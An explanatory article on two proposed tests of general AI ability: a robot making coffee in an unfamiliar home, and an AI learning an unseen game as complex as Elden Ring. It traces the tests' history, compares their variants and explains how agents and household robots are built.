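# The coffee test and unseen video games as tests of general AI ability

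## How do AI agents and robots work, and what is a test of general ability?

The coffee test and the new-game test are two proposed ways to check whether a machine has general ability, meaning it can handle tasks its makers never prepared it for. In the coffee test, which people often attribute to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot enters a house it has never been in and makes a pot of coffee. In the new-game test, an AI system has to learn a large, unfamiliar video game about as fast as a person does. The game should be roughly as complex as Elden Ring, a 2022 action game with an enormous map, many hard boss fights and few instructions.

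Researchers normally compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed procedures for testing and scoring them. Some popular benchmarks are exams written for humans, such as the SAT or the bar exam. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that people can't tell from a good score on such an exam whether the machine learned something flexible or repeated its training data. Testing a machine in an unfamiliar kitchen and testing it on an unfamiliar video game are two ways of trying to find out.

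### Skill, and the ability to acquire it

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could not have played a game of draughts. A person who hears the rules of a new board game might lose the first round badly and play a decent third one the same evening. Deep Blue would easily beat that person at chess, but it had no way of learning a new skill as the person did.

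The AI researcher François Chollet built his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* on this difference. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks that grew out of the paper, quotes his definition, which equates how intelligent a system is with its "skill-acquisition efficiency" across some chosen range of tasks, the scope. Efficiency here depends on three quantities. Priors are whatever the system has before it begins, whether evolution or an engineer put it there. Experience is the practice it gets. Generalisation difficulty is how far the situations in the test lie from the ones in practice. Simplifying a good deal, a system that reaches the required level of skill on a task earns

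$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

for that task, and its intelligence is the average over all the tasks in the scope. Chollet defines these quantities with algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Nobody can calculate such lengths for a real kitchen, so the formula is better as a guide to what a tester should hold fixed than as a measuring instrument.

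Priors and experience are in the denominator because developers with unlimited amounts of either can, as ARC Prize puts it, "buy" skill for a system. Suppose two systems play a game equally well, one after ten hours of practice and the other after a thousand years of simulated play. A test of skill gives them the same score, but the first has greater sample efficiency, meaning it needs less practice to reach a given level. If their priors are equal, the first is far more intelligent on Chollet's account. ARC Prize accordingly defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans.

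Chollet's definition covers any range of tasks, but the ARC-AGI benchmarks based on it consist of abstract puzzles and, in the latest version, small puzzle-like games. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may end up measuring aptitude at one class of puzzle. The coffee test and the new-game test also emphasise novelty, but they use settings that nobody designed as puzzles about abstraction. This makes them much harder to standardise, since kitchens, for example, vary in difficulty.

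### How an agent plays a video game

Claude, GPT and Gemini are general-purpose models, which are large models trained on text, images and other data to do many kinds of tasks. A model that takes in both images and text is also called a vision-language model (VLM). Such a model can't play a game on its own, because it turns an input into an output and then stops. The software around it, called a harness, makes it an agent, which is a system that acts repeatedly in pursuit of a goal.

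In each turn of the loop, the harness sends the model a screenshot of the game, the goal and a list of the available controls. The model returns a short piece of text, such as an instruction to hold the W key for one second and then press the space bar. The harness presses those keys, the character walks forward and jumps, and the loop starts again with a new screenshot. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Cradle that uses this interface, taking in screenshots and returning keyboard and mouse commands, across different games and ordinary computer programs.

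A long game produces far more screenshots than a model can take in at once, so the harness also keeps notes. These include records of particular episodes, summaries of hours of play, and procedures that worked once and might work again. In a game like Elden Ring, a useful note might record that a locked gate needs a key from the chapel, or that a certain boss always pauses before its heaviest swing. Luo and colleagues report a study of seven games in which summaries helped when experience could be condensed into a reusable strategy, while tasks that depended on exact details could benefit from keeping more of the original record. Notes can also become outdated. If the chapel key has already been used up, an agent that trusts its old note will keep returning to the chapel.

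Harnesses differ widely in how much of the playing they do for the model. One may pass on only the picture, while another may provide a written inventory, a list of legal moves and a ready-made command for walking to a chosen spot, so that the model doesn't have to recognise objects or steer. Luo and colleagues report that in a controlled experiment on NetHack, an old and very difficult dungeon game, a supplied library of coded skills nearly tripled how far models got without any training on the game. A game score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, which makes scores from different harnesses hard to compare.

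An older way to build a game-playing agent is reinforcement learning, or trial-and-error training that makes rewarded actions more likely. The agent begins by pressing buttons more or less at random. Whenever the score goes up, the training algorithm adjusts the agent's network to make the presses that led there more likely, and after an enormous number of games the agent can play superbly. AlphaStar learned StarCraft II with large-scale training of this kind, and OpenAI Five learned Dota 2. But such an agent has learned only one game, with its particular picture, controls and goals. Luo and colleagues point to experiments on old Atari games in which merely switching a game to a different mode could make a trained agent fail. They also distinguish a training recipe that works on many tasks from a skill that carries over between them. The program DreamerV3 used a single recipe on more than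 150 tasks, but it learned a separate model and a separate way of acting for each.

A specialist of this sort starts a new game with almost no knowledge and needs a vast amount of practice. A general-purpose model has already been trained on a great deal of text, including text about games. Its makers usually do not retrain it while it plays, so it can keep what it learns during the game only in its recent inputs and its notes. In Chollet's terms, the specialist's skill comes mostly from experience, whereas the general-purpose model acquired most of what it draws on before the game began.

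Speed is another difference. Large models are slow, and many experimenters get around this with paused play, a setup in which the game stops while the model computes its next action. The alternative is real-time play, where the game carries on regardless. Luo and colleagues give two measurements of what the pause is worth:

| Comparison | Game paused | Game running |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, average over four game benchmarks | 52.1 | 17.6 |
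| An 8-billion-parameter model trained on gameplay, same benchmarks | 33.9 | 29.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol against a faster decision model, six types of game | GPT-6.1 Sol ahead in five of the six | 1.51 against 13.51, out of 100 |

In both cases the large model wins if the game pauses while it responds, and loses otherwise. GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per response, long enough for a boss in Elden Ring to kill a player several times. People play without these pauses, so a comparison with them has to state whether the game paused for the model.

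### How a household robot moves

Moravec's paradox, described in 1988, is that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa. Computers can do long calculations that no person could manage, but most robots have failed to turn a doorknob, which a small child can do.

The usual way to control a household robot is to split the work into layers. If the instruction is to make coffee, a planning model at the top, generally a vision-language model (VLM), takes in the camera images and sets the next step, such as opening the cupboard to the left of the sink. In the middle, another model turns that step and the current images into movements of the arms and hands. On a robot with legs, a controller at the bottom keeps the body upright, because holding a heavy jug at arm's length shifts the robot's balance.

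The middle layer is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is trained to turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the term to RT-2, a 2023 system whose makers further trained a VLM to write out robot actions as if they were words. They hoped the model's general knowledge, such as what a mug is and where people keep them, would carry over into movement. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) contrasts "flat" systems, in which a single VLA turns instructions into movement without a separate planner, with hierarchical ones, in which a planning VLM directs one or more VLAs. Another option is to replace the VLA with a skill library, a set of ready-made routines, such as grasping an object at a given point, that the planner calls by writing code.

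The layers exist largely because of speed. *Helix*, an announcement from Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, describes a trade-off between VLMs, which are general but slow, and the networks that drive robot arms, which are fast but not general. The company's later system, presented in *Introducing Helix 02*, has three layers that run at very different rates. System 2 interprets the scene and the instruction and sets goals. System 1 takes input from cameras, touch sensors and joints and sends target positions to every joint 200 times a second. System 0 handles balance and contact at 1,000 steps a second. It is a fairly small network that learned in simulation to copy more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

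Kadam and Parsa give the standard notation for what a VLA computes, and it exposes a weakness that bears on the coffee test. A VLA is a function

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot observes at time $t$ (camera images, the instruction, the positions of its own joints) and $A_t$ is a short run of upcoming actions. The formula contains only the present moment. Most VLAs have no record of the past, as Kadam and Parsa note, and the minority that keep one are mostly models for finding a route. A robot that is looking for coffee in a strange kitchen needs to know which cupboards it has already opened, so either the planner has to remember this or some added memory does.

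Until recently, most training data for VLAs came from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance. An operator guides the robot's arms through a task, such as putting a cup on a shelf, while the system records the camera images and the movements together. After training on thousands of these recordings, the model can produce the movements from the images alone. Collecting the data is slow and expensive because each hour of it requires an hour of work by a person and a robot. π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, was trained on about 10,000 hours. Developers have therefore begun to add video of people doing things with their own hands, and teleoperation's share of the data is falling. Kadam and Parsa report that NVIDIA used 20,000 hours of first-person human video in training GR00T N1.7. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that the company's robots learned to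 find their way through clutter from human video alone.

A person can also use teleoperation to do the job itself from a distance, and on video this may look exactly like a robot acting alone. An intervention is any human help during a trial, from putting a dropped cup back on the counter to taking over the controls. A success rate means little unless the testers state how they counted interventions.

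### What a fair test has to control

Contamination occurs when a system's training data includes a test's content or guides to it. This generalizes Mitchell's worry about exams. Elden Ring clearly has this problem, because players have posted many maps, walkthroughs and boss strategies online. A model that beats the game after training on those has shown that it can use a guide, which is a real ability, but not the general ability the test is meant to measure.

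Robots have a similar problem. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and several VLAs now score above 97% on it. Kadam and Parsa report that when other researchers moved the objects slightly from their training positions, OpenVLA and π0 fell from above 90% on the standard version to 0%. A later model, π0.5, still scored 38% on one group of tasks. In a separate set of trials, changing the camera angle or the robot's starting pose cut success from about 95% to under 30%. These drops strongly suggest that a good part of the original scores came from memorised positions.

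This is why the homes and games in these tests have to be unseen, in the sense that the system had no data from them in training. As Physical Intelligence noted when it announced *π0.5* (2025), every home has different objects in different places. Developers use the word "unseen" for different things, however. When Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in September 2026, it rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area from which it had collected no data. It used an AI model and human reviewers to check that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the data for those tasks, and it counted a trial as a failure after a single safety intervention. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 explains in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* (on Figure's 30 rented homes) that the robot had already trained on the three chores, tidying, bed-making and towel-folding, in other places, so only the homes and objects were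 unseen.

Finally, a test needs a human baseline, the score of people tested under the same conditions. Without one, a claim that a machine learns "about as fast as a person" is meaningless. Setting a baseline is complicated because people bring priors too. Someone who has played action games for ten years already knows to watch for an enemy's wind-up and roll at the last moment, and will get through the opening hours of Elden Ring much faster than someone who has never held a controller. The same machine could pass or fail depending on which of these two people sets the baseline.

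## What does the coffee test ask of a robot?

### From a prediction to a test

The coffee test began as a prediction that no robot would ever make a cup of coffee. Steve Wozniak made it in an interview that the magazine PC World ran on 19 July 2007, and four days later a blog post, Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007), quoted much of it and disagreed. "We never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee, never," Wozniak said. He listed what the job involves: walking to a house, opening the door, going the wrong way, turning back, finding the kitchen and spotting something that might be a coffee machine. He reckoned that people spend 10 or 20 years learning to do all this. The wrong turn and the search for the kitchen only make sense in a house the robot doesn't know, though Wozniak doesn't use the phrase "unfamiliar house" in the passages the post quotes.

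Two years later, somebody turned the prediction into a test. In October 2009 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel organised a workshop at the University of Tennessee to draw up a roadmap towards AGI. The participants wanted tasks that a general intelligence could do but a program hand-written for one purpose could not. *AGI Roadmap meeting*, a report from the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that follows emerging technologies, describes one such task and calls it "the Wozniak Test". The report has no byline, but its writer, who mentions having proposed the test, was almost certainly the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall. Hall's *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as the institute's president in 2009 and 2010, and he co-wrote the workshop's published paper with eleven others. That paper, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and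 colleagues, 2012), repeats the test almost word for word.

The group later made a much bigger claim for the test. Hall had offered coffee-making as a first hurdle, a *pons asinorum*, which is the old name for an early theorem in Euclid that weak students couldn't get past. By 2012 the group was calling it the equivalent, for machines with bodies, of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation.

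The name "coffee test" comes from a shorter version that Goertzel and co-authors published in 2012. *What is AGI?* (2013), an explainer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes this version, in which a robot goes into an average American house and works out how to make coffee, including identifying the machine, understanding its buttons and finding the coffee in a cabinet. An entry in Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* has much the same wording but credits the test to Wozniak. Wozniak seems to have come round to the idea. Assembly Magazine reports that he challenged inventors to build a robot that could walk into his house in Silicon Valley and brew a perfect cup, and that he thought this a suitable goal for some 15-year-old.

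### From the front door to the served cup

In Hall's procedure, the testers put the robot at the door of an ordinary house or flat. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's makers and no special knowledge of robotics. The robot has to ring or knock, explain itself, and wait to be invited in. Then it must find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make coffee the way the householder likes it, and serve it in a different room. Nobody may help it physically, but it may ask questions. It will have to ask some, because it can't tell by looking how much sugar a person takes.

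Hall describes brewing the coffee in only a few words, though it is most of the work. In a home with a filter machine or a workable substitute, the whole job takes about twelve steps.

| Step | Ability it needs | A realistic way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ring or knock | Spotting a small fixture and pressing it gently | The robot presses the lens of a camera doorbell instead of the button |
| 2. Explain itself and go in | Speech and social judgement | It has come to the wrong flat and doesn't realise |
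| 3. Find the kitchen | Navigation and reading gestures | The householder points down the hall, and the robot opens a wardrobe |
| 4. Ask how the householder takes coffee | Conversation and memory | It remembers the milk but forgets "decaf" |
| 5. Identify the coffee maker | Recognising an unfamiliar device and how it brews | It takes a moka pot for a jug and keeps looking for a machine |
| 6. Find the coffee | Searching and reading labels | It finds beans, but the home has no grinder |
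| 7. Find a filter | Improvising | The box is empty, and it brews without one |
| 8. Fill the machine with water | Handling liquids and judging what fits where | The sink is full of dishes, so the jug won't go under the tap |
| 9. Measure and load the coffee | Fine hand movements | It leaves the basket slightly open, and the machine leaks |
| 10. Start the brew | Working out controls | It starts the cleaning cycle |
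| 11. Pour | Controlling force and flow | Every mug is dirty, and it pours into one anyway |
| 12. Carry the cup to another room | Moving steadily around people and pets | The door has swung shut, and the robot has no free hand |

The difficulty depends heavily on what equipment the householder owns. A capsule machine removes steps 7 and 9 almost entirely, because the capsule holds a measured dose and its own filter. A moka pot, in which pressure from the heated lower chamber pushes water up through the grounds, also needs no paper filter, but the robot has to unscrew it, fill the correct half, screw it tight again and use the stove. Adams and colleagues also expect the robot to cope with incomplete equipment. They point out that a drip pot still works without its top, but a percolator does not, because it throws hot water up against the lid. They suggest the robot might know this by simulating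 the physics or by generalising from coffee makers it has observed.

Robots could already do some of these things separately in 2009, but Hall thought they lacked the ability to combine them without anyone setting up the task. A robot in a stranger's kitchen has to "find the problems as well as to solve them", for example by noticing for itself that the filter box is empty. In an ordinary robotics experiment, the researchers define the problem in advance.

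In *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*, LessWrong user philh describes testing the planning half of the job by acting as the robot's body. He sent photographs of his London flat to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, and followed its instructions. The model overlooked the kitchen door, never found the kettle and had him use a saucepan instead. It mistook cocoa for instant coffee, though the coffee jar was right beside it, and he couldn't light the gas stove by following its directions. A commenter later finished in six minutes using the newer GPT-5.5, with only one plausible mistake, though that kitchen was next to the front door. For the physical half, the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a teleoperator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee so that humanoid robots can learn the movement.

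Hall used a ten-year-old as the standard for the robot. Most children of that age can make coffee once they have a little experience, and he guessed that a week of demonstrations and practice, in different homes and with different methods, would prepare one for the vast majority of homes. Adams and colleagues dropped the words "I would guess" in their 2012 paper, although they cite no experiment with children. Hall set no similar limit on the robot's practice, but the amount matters by Chollet's measure. A robot that needed thousands of hours of demonstrations would be a less efficient learner than the child, unless the child's ten years of living in houses count as a large amount of relevant experience.

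### How the versions differ

Other people have changed the test in ways that make it easier, harder or both. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa used a kitchen-only version in a bet on AGI that they offered Elon Musk. Their terms, published in Fortune (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022), required the machine to work as a competent cook in any random kitchen. The robot would no longer have to get through the front door and hallway or serve anything, but it might have to do other kitchen tasks, such as chopping an onion.

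In a later bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, Marcus left out physical tasks such as this one, partly so that the result wouldn't depend on unpredictable advances in hardware. The same worry applies to every version of the coffee test. A robot might fail because its fingers are clumsy, even if its judgement is good, or because it doesn't know what a percolator is, and a pass-or-fail result doesn't show which.

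Whether the robot may ask questions also makes a large difference. If the householder says the coffee is in the second cupboard, behind the rice, the robot doesn't have to search the kitchen. Hall put no limit on questions, so a robot could in principle hold up one jar after another and ask whether it was coffee. The short versions that Goertzel and Wikipedia give don't mention a householder, so a robot taking one of those would presumably have to search alone, but it wouldn't need to hold a conversation.

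Hall also gave no time limit. Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, has a question with one, about whether any robot will pass the test before 2029. The robot has 20 minutes to enter an unfamiliar home, find the kitchen and make the coffee, and one publicly documented success is enough. The question's author calls 20 minutes comparable to an average person's time. It looks generous, since a commenter on philh's post guessed that someone experienced would need about seven minutes in a strange house, including the milk and sugar.

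In *The robot coffee test*, the investor Alexander Gunz (2026) quotes a much stricter definition, under which the robot must succeed in three unfamiliar places as complex as an ordinary home, without making any mistakes. He gives 2034 as the median expert forecast. Traders on Manifold put the chance of a success before 2029, under their easier rules, at 73%. The difference in wording probably explains some of the gap, but it can't explain all of it, because different people made the two forecasts.

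The number of successes matters, but none of these definitions states what share of homes the robot has to manage, and Hall's "vast majority" describes the child. If a robot can make coffee in only one home in ten, and its makers try ten homes, they have about a 65% chance of at least one success to publish. Success in three homes in a row is better evidence, but a robot that works in half of all homes would still achieve that one time in eight.

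Hall's rules are also vague about who chooses the homes. He wanted a householder with no ties to the team, but a company with a hundred such volunteers could pick the one with a tidy flat and a capsule machine on the counter without breaking them. Drawing addresses at random would prevent this. Wozniak's challenge has the opposite problem, because everyone knows in advance that the house will be his.

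### Twelve steps in a row

If the robot must complete all twelve steps, and each succeeds independently with probability $p$, its chance of making a cup of coffee is $p^{12}$. That is about 54% when each step succeeds 95% of the time, and about 89% at 99%. *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports that Apple's HALO system for a humanoid robot reached 91% success in real interiors it had not seen. If each of the twelve steps succeeded at that rate, the robot would complete all of them about 32% of the time.

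So far the robot gets one attempt at each step. People don't work like this. Someone who opens the wrong cupboard closes it and opens another. Let $d$ be the share of failures that the robot notices and is able to try again, once, with the same chance of success as before. The overall chance becomes

$$\left(p + (1-p)\,d\,p\right)^{12}$$

| Success at first try, per step | Failures that get a second try | Chance of coffee |
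|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 54% |
| 95% | Half | 73% |
| 95% | All | 97% |
| 99% | None | 89% |

A robot that works 95% of the time and can always retry therefore does better than one that works 99% of the time and can't. It only has to catch about 84% of its failures to match the second robot. For a developer, catching failures is probably easier in many cases than preventing them, since it's usually simpler to see that a mug is lying on its side than to make sure the robot never knocks one over.

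The assumption about retries is the weakest, though. A robot that has mistaken cocoa for coffee will probably make the same mistake if it looks at the same jar from the same angle. It needs to recognise that its first answer may be wrong and check it another way, such as by turning the jar round, smelling the contents if it has the sensor, or asking the householder. One of philh's commenters would have been more impressed if Claude had noticed that it was misidentifying objects and asked for more photographs. Retrying may also be impossible. If the robot drops the glass jug or puts coffee grounds in the water tank, the test is probably over, because nobody may help it.

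The steps are not independent either, because a dark, cluttered kitchen makes nearly all of them harder. If the robot's success rate per step is 99% in half of all homes and 91% in the other half, the average is still 95%, but it makes coffee in about 60% of homes instead of 54%. The failures are concentrated in the difficult homes, which is another reason why it matters who chooses the homes.

A robot's chance of passing also depends heavily on how we read "without making any mistakes" in the definition that Gunz quotes. Making coffee in three homes takes 36 steps. If every slip counts as a mistake, a robot that succeeds at 95% per step has about a 16% chance of passing. If it can retry each step once and only uncorrected slips count, its chance rises to about 91%. The second reading seems closer to what Wozniak had in mind, since he included going the wrong way and turning back among the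 steps of making coffee.

### The employment test and the model car

Adams and colleagues describe the Wozniak Test as a special case of the employment test, which Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed in 2005 as a replacement for the Turing test. AI programs would have to do the jobs that people do for pay, and progress would be the fraction of those jobs they could do acceptably. Nilsson's lecture slides list the two tests together under the question of how anyone would know whether a computer was intelligent.

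The Foresight Institute reproduces Nilsson's sample of jobs from an American employment listing, which includes paralegal, roofer's helper, geographer, home health aide, and marriage and family counsellor. The sample also includes "maid and housekeeping cleaner", a job that the institute's writer thinks already includes the Wozniak Test and more. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that nobody would ever automate all of these jobs. He replied by asking what else they thought "human-level" meant, since humans do all of them.

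Nilsson's test has two advantages over the coffee test. It gives a fraction instead of a pass or a fail, and a developer can't raise the score very far by concentrating on one chore. But it is far more expensive to run, and somebody has to decide what counts as acceptable work in jobs such as marriage counselling. MIRI notes that Nilsson later changed the test to count any job that machines could automate, even if no employer had done so, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway. MIRI suggested giving machines a vocational exam for each job, but conceded that this was a little unfair because probably no single person could pass many of them.

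A well-known question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Barnett, 2020), includes a very different physical task among its conditions for a general AI system. Given suitable hardware and human-readable instructions, the system must be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent. Under the Metaculus criteria, one demonstration is enough. The other conditions include a demanding version of the Turing test.

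Building the model car probably takes more careful handling than making coffee, since a detailed kit has many small parts and a mistake early on may only show up much later. In most other respects it is easier. The parts come in a box and the instructions list them. The robot doesn't have to search a stranger's cupboards, talk to anyone or work out what to do. Developers can also buy the same kit and practise on it, which they can't do with a home they have never seen. A robot could plausibly pass either test and fail the other.

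In December 2026, the Metaculus estimate for when a system would meet all the conditions was April 2030, about three and a half years earlier than the date estimated in October 2025. It isn't a forecast for the robot alone, because it covers all the conditions together.

### Did Wozniak confuse learning with problem-solving?

Wozniak claimed that people take 10 or 20 years to learn to make coffee. The blogger at Charcoal Design thought he had confused that learning with the process he then described, finding the way around a strange house, which people do in seconds. The blogger argued that most of the years go into learning to walk and make other basic movements, which engineers can program into a robot. Deep Blue, for example, didn't have to learn chess as Kasparov did, because its programmers learned what worked and wrote it into the program.

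This is a good objection to Wozniak's argument. He inferred from the task's complexity that a machine could only learn it, never be programmed to do it, but that doesn't follow. The objection also undermines his "never", since people solve the problem in seconds using abilities they already have, and a machine with similar abilities might solve it too.

But the blogger wrote that his alternative, programming, works only if people can fully understand the problem in advance. They can do that for chess, which has fixed rules, but not for a stranger's kitchen. Hall made roughly this point about his own test. A developer could store a list of every coffee maker ever manufactured, but writing out the hand movements for each one, in every possible arrangement of counter, cupboard and tin, would take a prohibitive amount of work. The blogger also admitted that people don't understand their own walking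 well enough to write it down as instructions. Robot makers have since moved largely in Wozniak's direction. Figure, for example, switched from hand-written balance code to a trained network.

The distinction is still useful because it separates what happens before the test from what happens during it. A robot may spend twenty minutes in the house, where it has to solve many problems but can learn little beyond details such as where the mugs are kept. It did nearly all of its learning earlier, in other kitchens or in simulation, and the test checks whether that learning carries over. A large video game takes a person dozens of hours, which gives much more opportunity to measure learning as it happens.

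## What would a test on a new game as complex as Elden Ring involve?

### What Elden Ring demands of a player

In Elden Ring, the player controls a lone fighter in a ruined fantasy kingdom. Most people need dozens of hours to reach one of its endings, and they spend much of that time losing fights. After a short tutorial, the player enters open country with no quest log and very few instructions. Some checkpoints give off a faint ray of light that points roughly towards the next important boss, but a player who simply follows the rays will arrive far too weak. Near the first checkpoint, an armoured knight patrols the road on horseback. New players who attack him nearly always die, so it makes sense to go elsewhere and come back stronger.

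Fights happen in real time, and opening the menu doesn't pause them. Attacking, sprinting and rolling all use the same stamina bar, so a player who attacks too many times can't dodge the counterattack. Nothing can hurt the character during part of a roll, so timing rolls is one of the most important skills in the game. Margit, the first major boss for many players, holds some of his swings in the air unnaturally long, which catches players who roll as soon as his arm moves. They usually have to die to these attacks several times before they learn about the delay.

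Players earn runes by killing enemies and can spend them on equipment or on raising any of eight attributes, such as strength, endurance and faith. A character who dies drops all their runes. The player can go back for them, but they disappear if the character dies again on the way. The attributes determine which weapons and spells the character can use well, so a player who spreads runes evenly across all eight may find ten hours later that the character isn't good at anything.

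*Towards an agent to beat Skyrim* examines in detail what an agent would need to finish Skyrim, a 2011 fantasy game that also has a huge open world. The agent would have no Skyrim data in its training, would receive only the game's picture and sound, and would have to play without pauses. The writer thought a very simple program might be able to finish the game by walking towards the nearest quest marker and attacking whenever a red dot appeared on the compass. To find out, the writer played through the game and noted everything an agent would have to be able to do.

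In Skyrim, the simple program would get into trouble early. The straight line from the first cave to the first village runs over a cliff that will probably kill the character, so the agent has to remember the cliff and go round it. To open a door in an early tomb, the player has to work out that symbols on an object in the inventory correspond to symbols on the door. Many later steps depend on something a character said, with no marker to help. Fast travel saves a lot of time, but only players who explore the map screen discover it. The writer came to think that an agent able to finish Skyrim on these terms might have to be an AGI. This is one player's judgement, and no agent was tested. Most of these difficulties also apply to Elden Ring, which is probably harder in at least one respect because it has no quest markers for the simple program to follow.

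Researchers had good reasons to start with simpler games. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (2025) contrasts abstract games such as chess, draughts and Go with video games, which typically model the real world in simplified form and include many computer-controlled characters. Old Atari games are somewhere in between.

| Ability | Example in Elden Ring | Chess and Go | Atari games |
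|---|---|---|---|
| Acting in real time | Rolling as the sword comes down | Not needed | Needed |
| Working out the rules | Discovering what an attribute does | Not needed, as the rules are known | Needed, but the rules are few |
| Acting without seeing everything | Entering a dark room that may hold an ambush | Not needed | Needed in some games |
| Understanding language | Following a merchant's hint | Not needed | Hardly needed |
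| Finding a way through a 3D world | Reaching a castle visible across a ravine | Not needed | Hardly needed |
| Choosing what to attempt next | Leaving a boss for later | Not needed, as the goal is always to win | Seldom needed, as the score shows progress |
| Remembering things for many hours | Returning to a locked door with the right key | Not needed | Seldom needed, as most games are short |

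Chess and Go are still much harder than Elden Ring in one respect, because players must calculate many moves ahead against a strong opponent. Beating Margit, an early boss in Elden Ring, doesn't require looking 15 moves ahead. A machine could therefore be superhuman at Go and hopeless at Elden Ring, or the other way round.

Elden Ring is only an example of size and difficulty here. The test needs a new game of that size because so many guides to Elden Ring exist.

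### Competitions with unseen rules

Researchers have been testing programs on unfamiliar games for more than twenty years, though the games were much smaller than Elden Ring. In General Game Playing, a program receives the rules of a game it has never played and must start playing competently within a strict time limit. Stanford University organised an international competition, first held in 2005, in which the rules, including the legal moves and winning conditions, were written in formal logic (Sacré, 2025, *Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System*). Programmers could not prepare for a particular game, so the program had to work out how to play well without the kind of game-specific knowledge that programmers had built into Deep Blue.

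ClunePlayer won in 2005 by building a simplified model of each game from its rules and using it to judge positions. CadiaPlayer, which won in 2007, 2008 and 2012, used a different method that has been influential since. It simulated many games from the current position to the end, then chose the move that tended to lead to the best results. This method needs very little understanding of the game, but it needs a fast and exactly correct simulator, which the rules provide in General Game Playing.

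A new player of Elden Ring has to infer the rules from what happens on the screen, without a list of statements from which to calculate what Margit will do next. The original rules language also covered only games without chance or hidden information, although researchers later extended it. Stanford's competition was last held in 2016, and in 2022 a new one started using Ludii, a system that describes board games in a more readable language.

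The General Video Game Playing Competition applied the idea to video games. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University and one of its creators, explained it in *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016). Entrants submit a program, and the organisers run it on several games that its designer has never seen. Togelius argued that video games as a whole require every form of intelligence except perhaps those closely tied to bodily movement. If he is right, the coffee test covers roughly the abilities that video games don't test. He expected the next advances to come from combining neural networks, evolutionary algorithms and the kind of simulation-based search that CadiaPlayer used, and did not list language models.

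### Four versions of the test

People have since proposed tests on ordinary commercial games. The conditions of these similar-sounding tests differ enough that a system could easily pass one and fail another.

A forecasting question from 2020 was about an AI that could play games chosen at random from a very large and diverse set, such as a representative sample of Steam, the main online shop for PC games. None of the games could have appeared in the AI's training data, and it had to play about as well as a casual player trying the game for the first time.

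*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, included a milestone in which a system must play a randomly selected computer game, possibly a difficult one, about as well as a human novice after playing it for less than ten minutes. The system may train on other games first. An easier milestone was to beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. According to the survey, the first well-known neural network to learn Atari games used hundreds of hours of play.

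The blogger Scott Alexander wrote the most detailed conditions, for Manifold's question about 2028, *will an AI be able to play randomly selected computer games*. The AI must cope with a wide variety of games, such as shooters, strategy games and flight simulators. Its programmers get days, not months, to connect it to each game, and it gets no chance to practise. It has to play at least as well as an amateur who hasn't practised either, which Alexander points out "might be very badly". It must also improve at a rate not too far from the amateur's, though ten times slower is acceptable. The AI only has to meet these standards in more than half of the games.

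In 2026, Togelius and his co-authors proposed the strictest test. According to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, a model would have to win the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without previous training on any of them, in about the time a person would need.

| Version | Games | Practice | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting question, 2020 | A diverse random set, such as a sample of Steam | None, and no training data from the games | A casual player's first try |
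| Survey of researchers | One random game | Under ten minutes, plus any other games | A human novice |
| Alexander's question | A wide variety; more than half must succeed | None beforehand | An unpractised amateur, with learning at most about ten times slower |
| Togelius's proposal | The top 100 on Steam or the App Store | As long as a person would need | Winning |

The proposed tests would differ greatly for a game as large as Elden Ring. After ten minutes, a human novice has made a character, seen the introduction and quite possibly died once. Matching that novice would be little evidence that a system could finish the game, so the survey's version would mostly test early play. Alexander's question also covers improvement. If a person needs 50 hours to reach a certain level, an AI that learns ten times more slowly would still count, though it would need 500 hours, or about three weeks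 of non-stop play. Togelius's proposal makes no allowance for slower learning.

The allowance could easily decide the result. Popular Science reports that an agent trained with a curiosity-based form of reinforcement learning may need about 37 hours of continuous play to finish a game, while people usually work out even completely new mechanics in under ten hours. Finishing a game isn't quite the same as working out its mechanics, but a gap of that size would be acceptable under Alexander's rules and too large under Togelius's.

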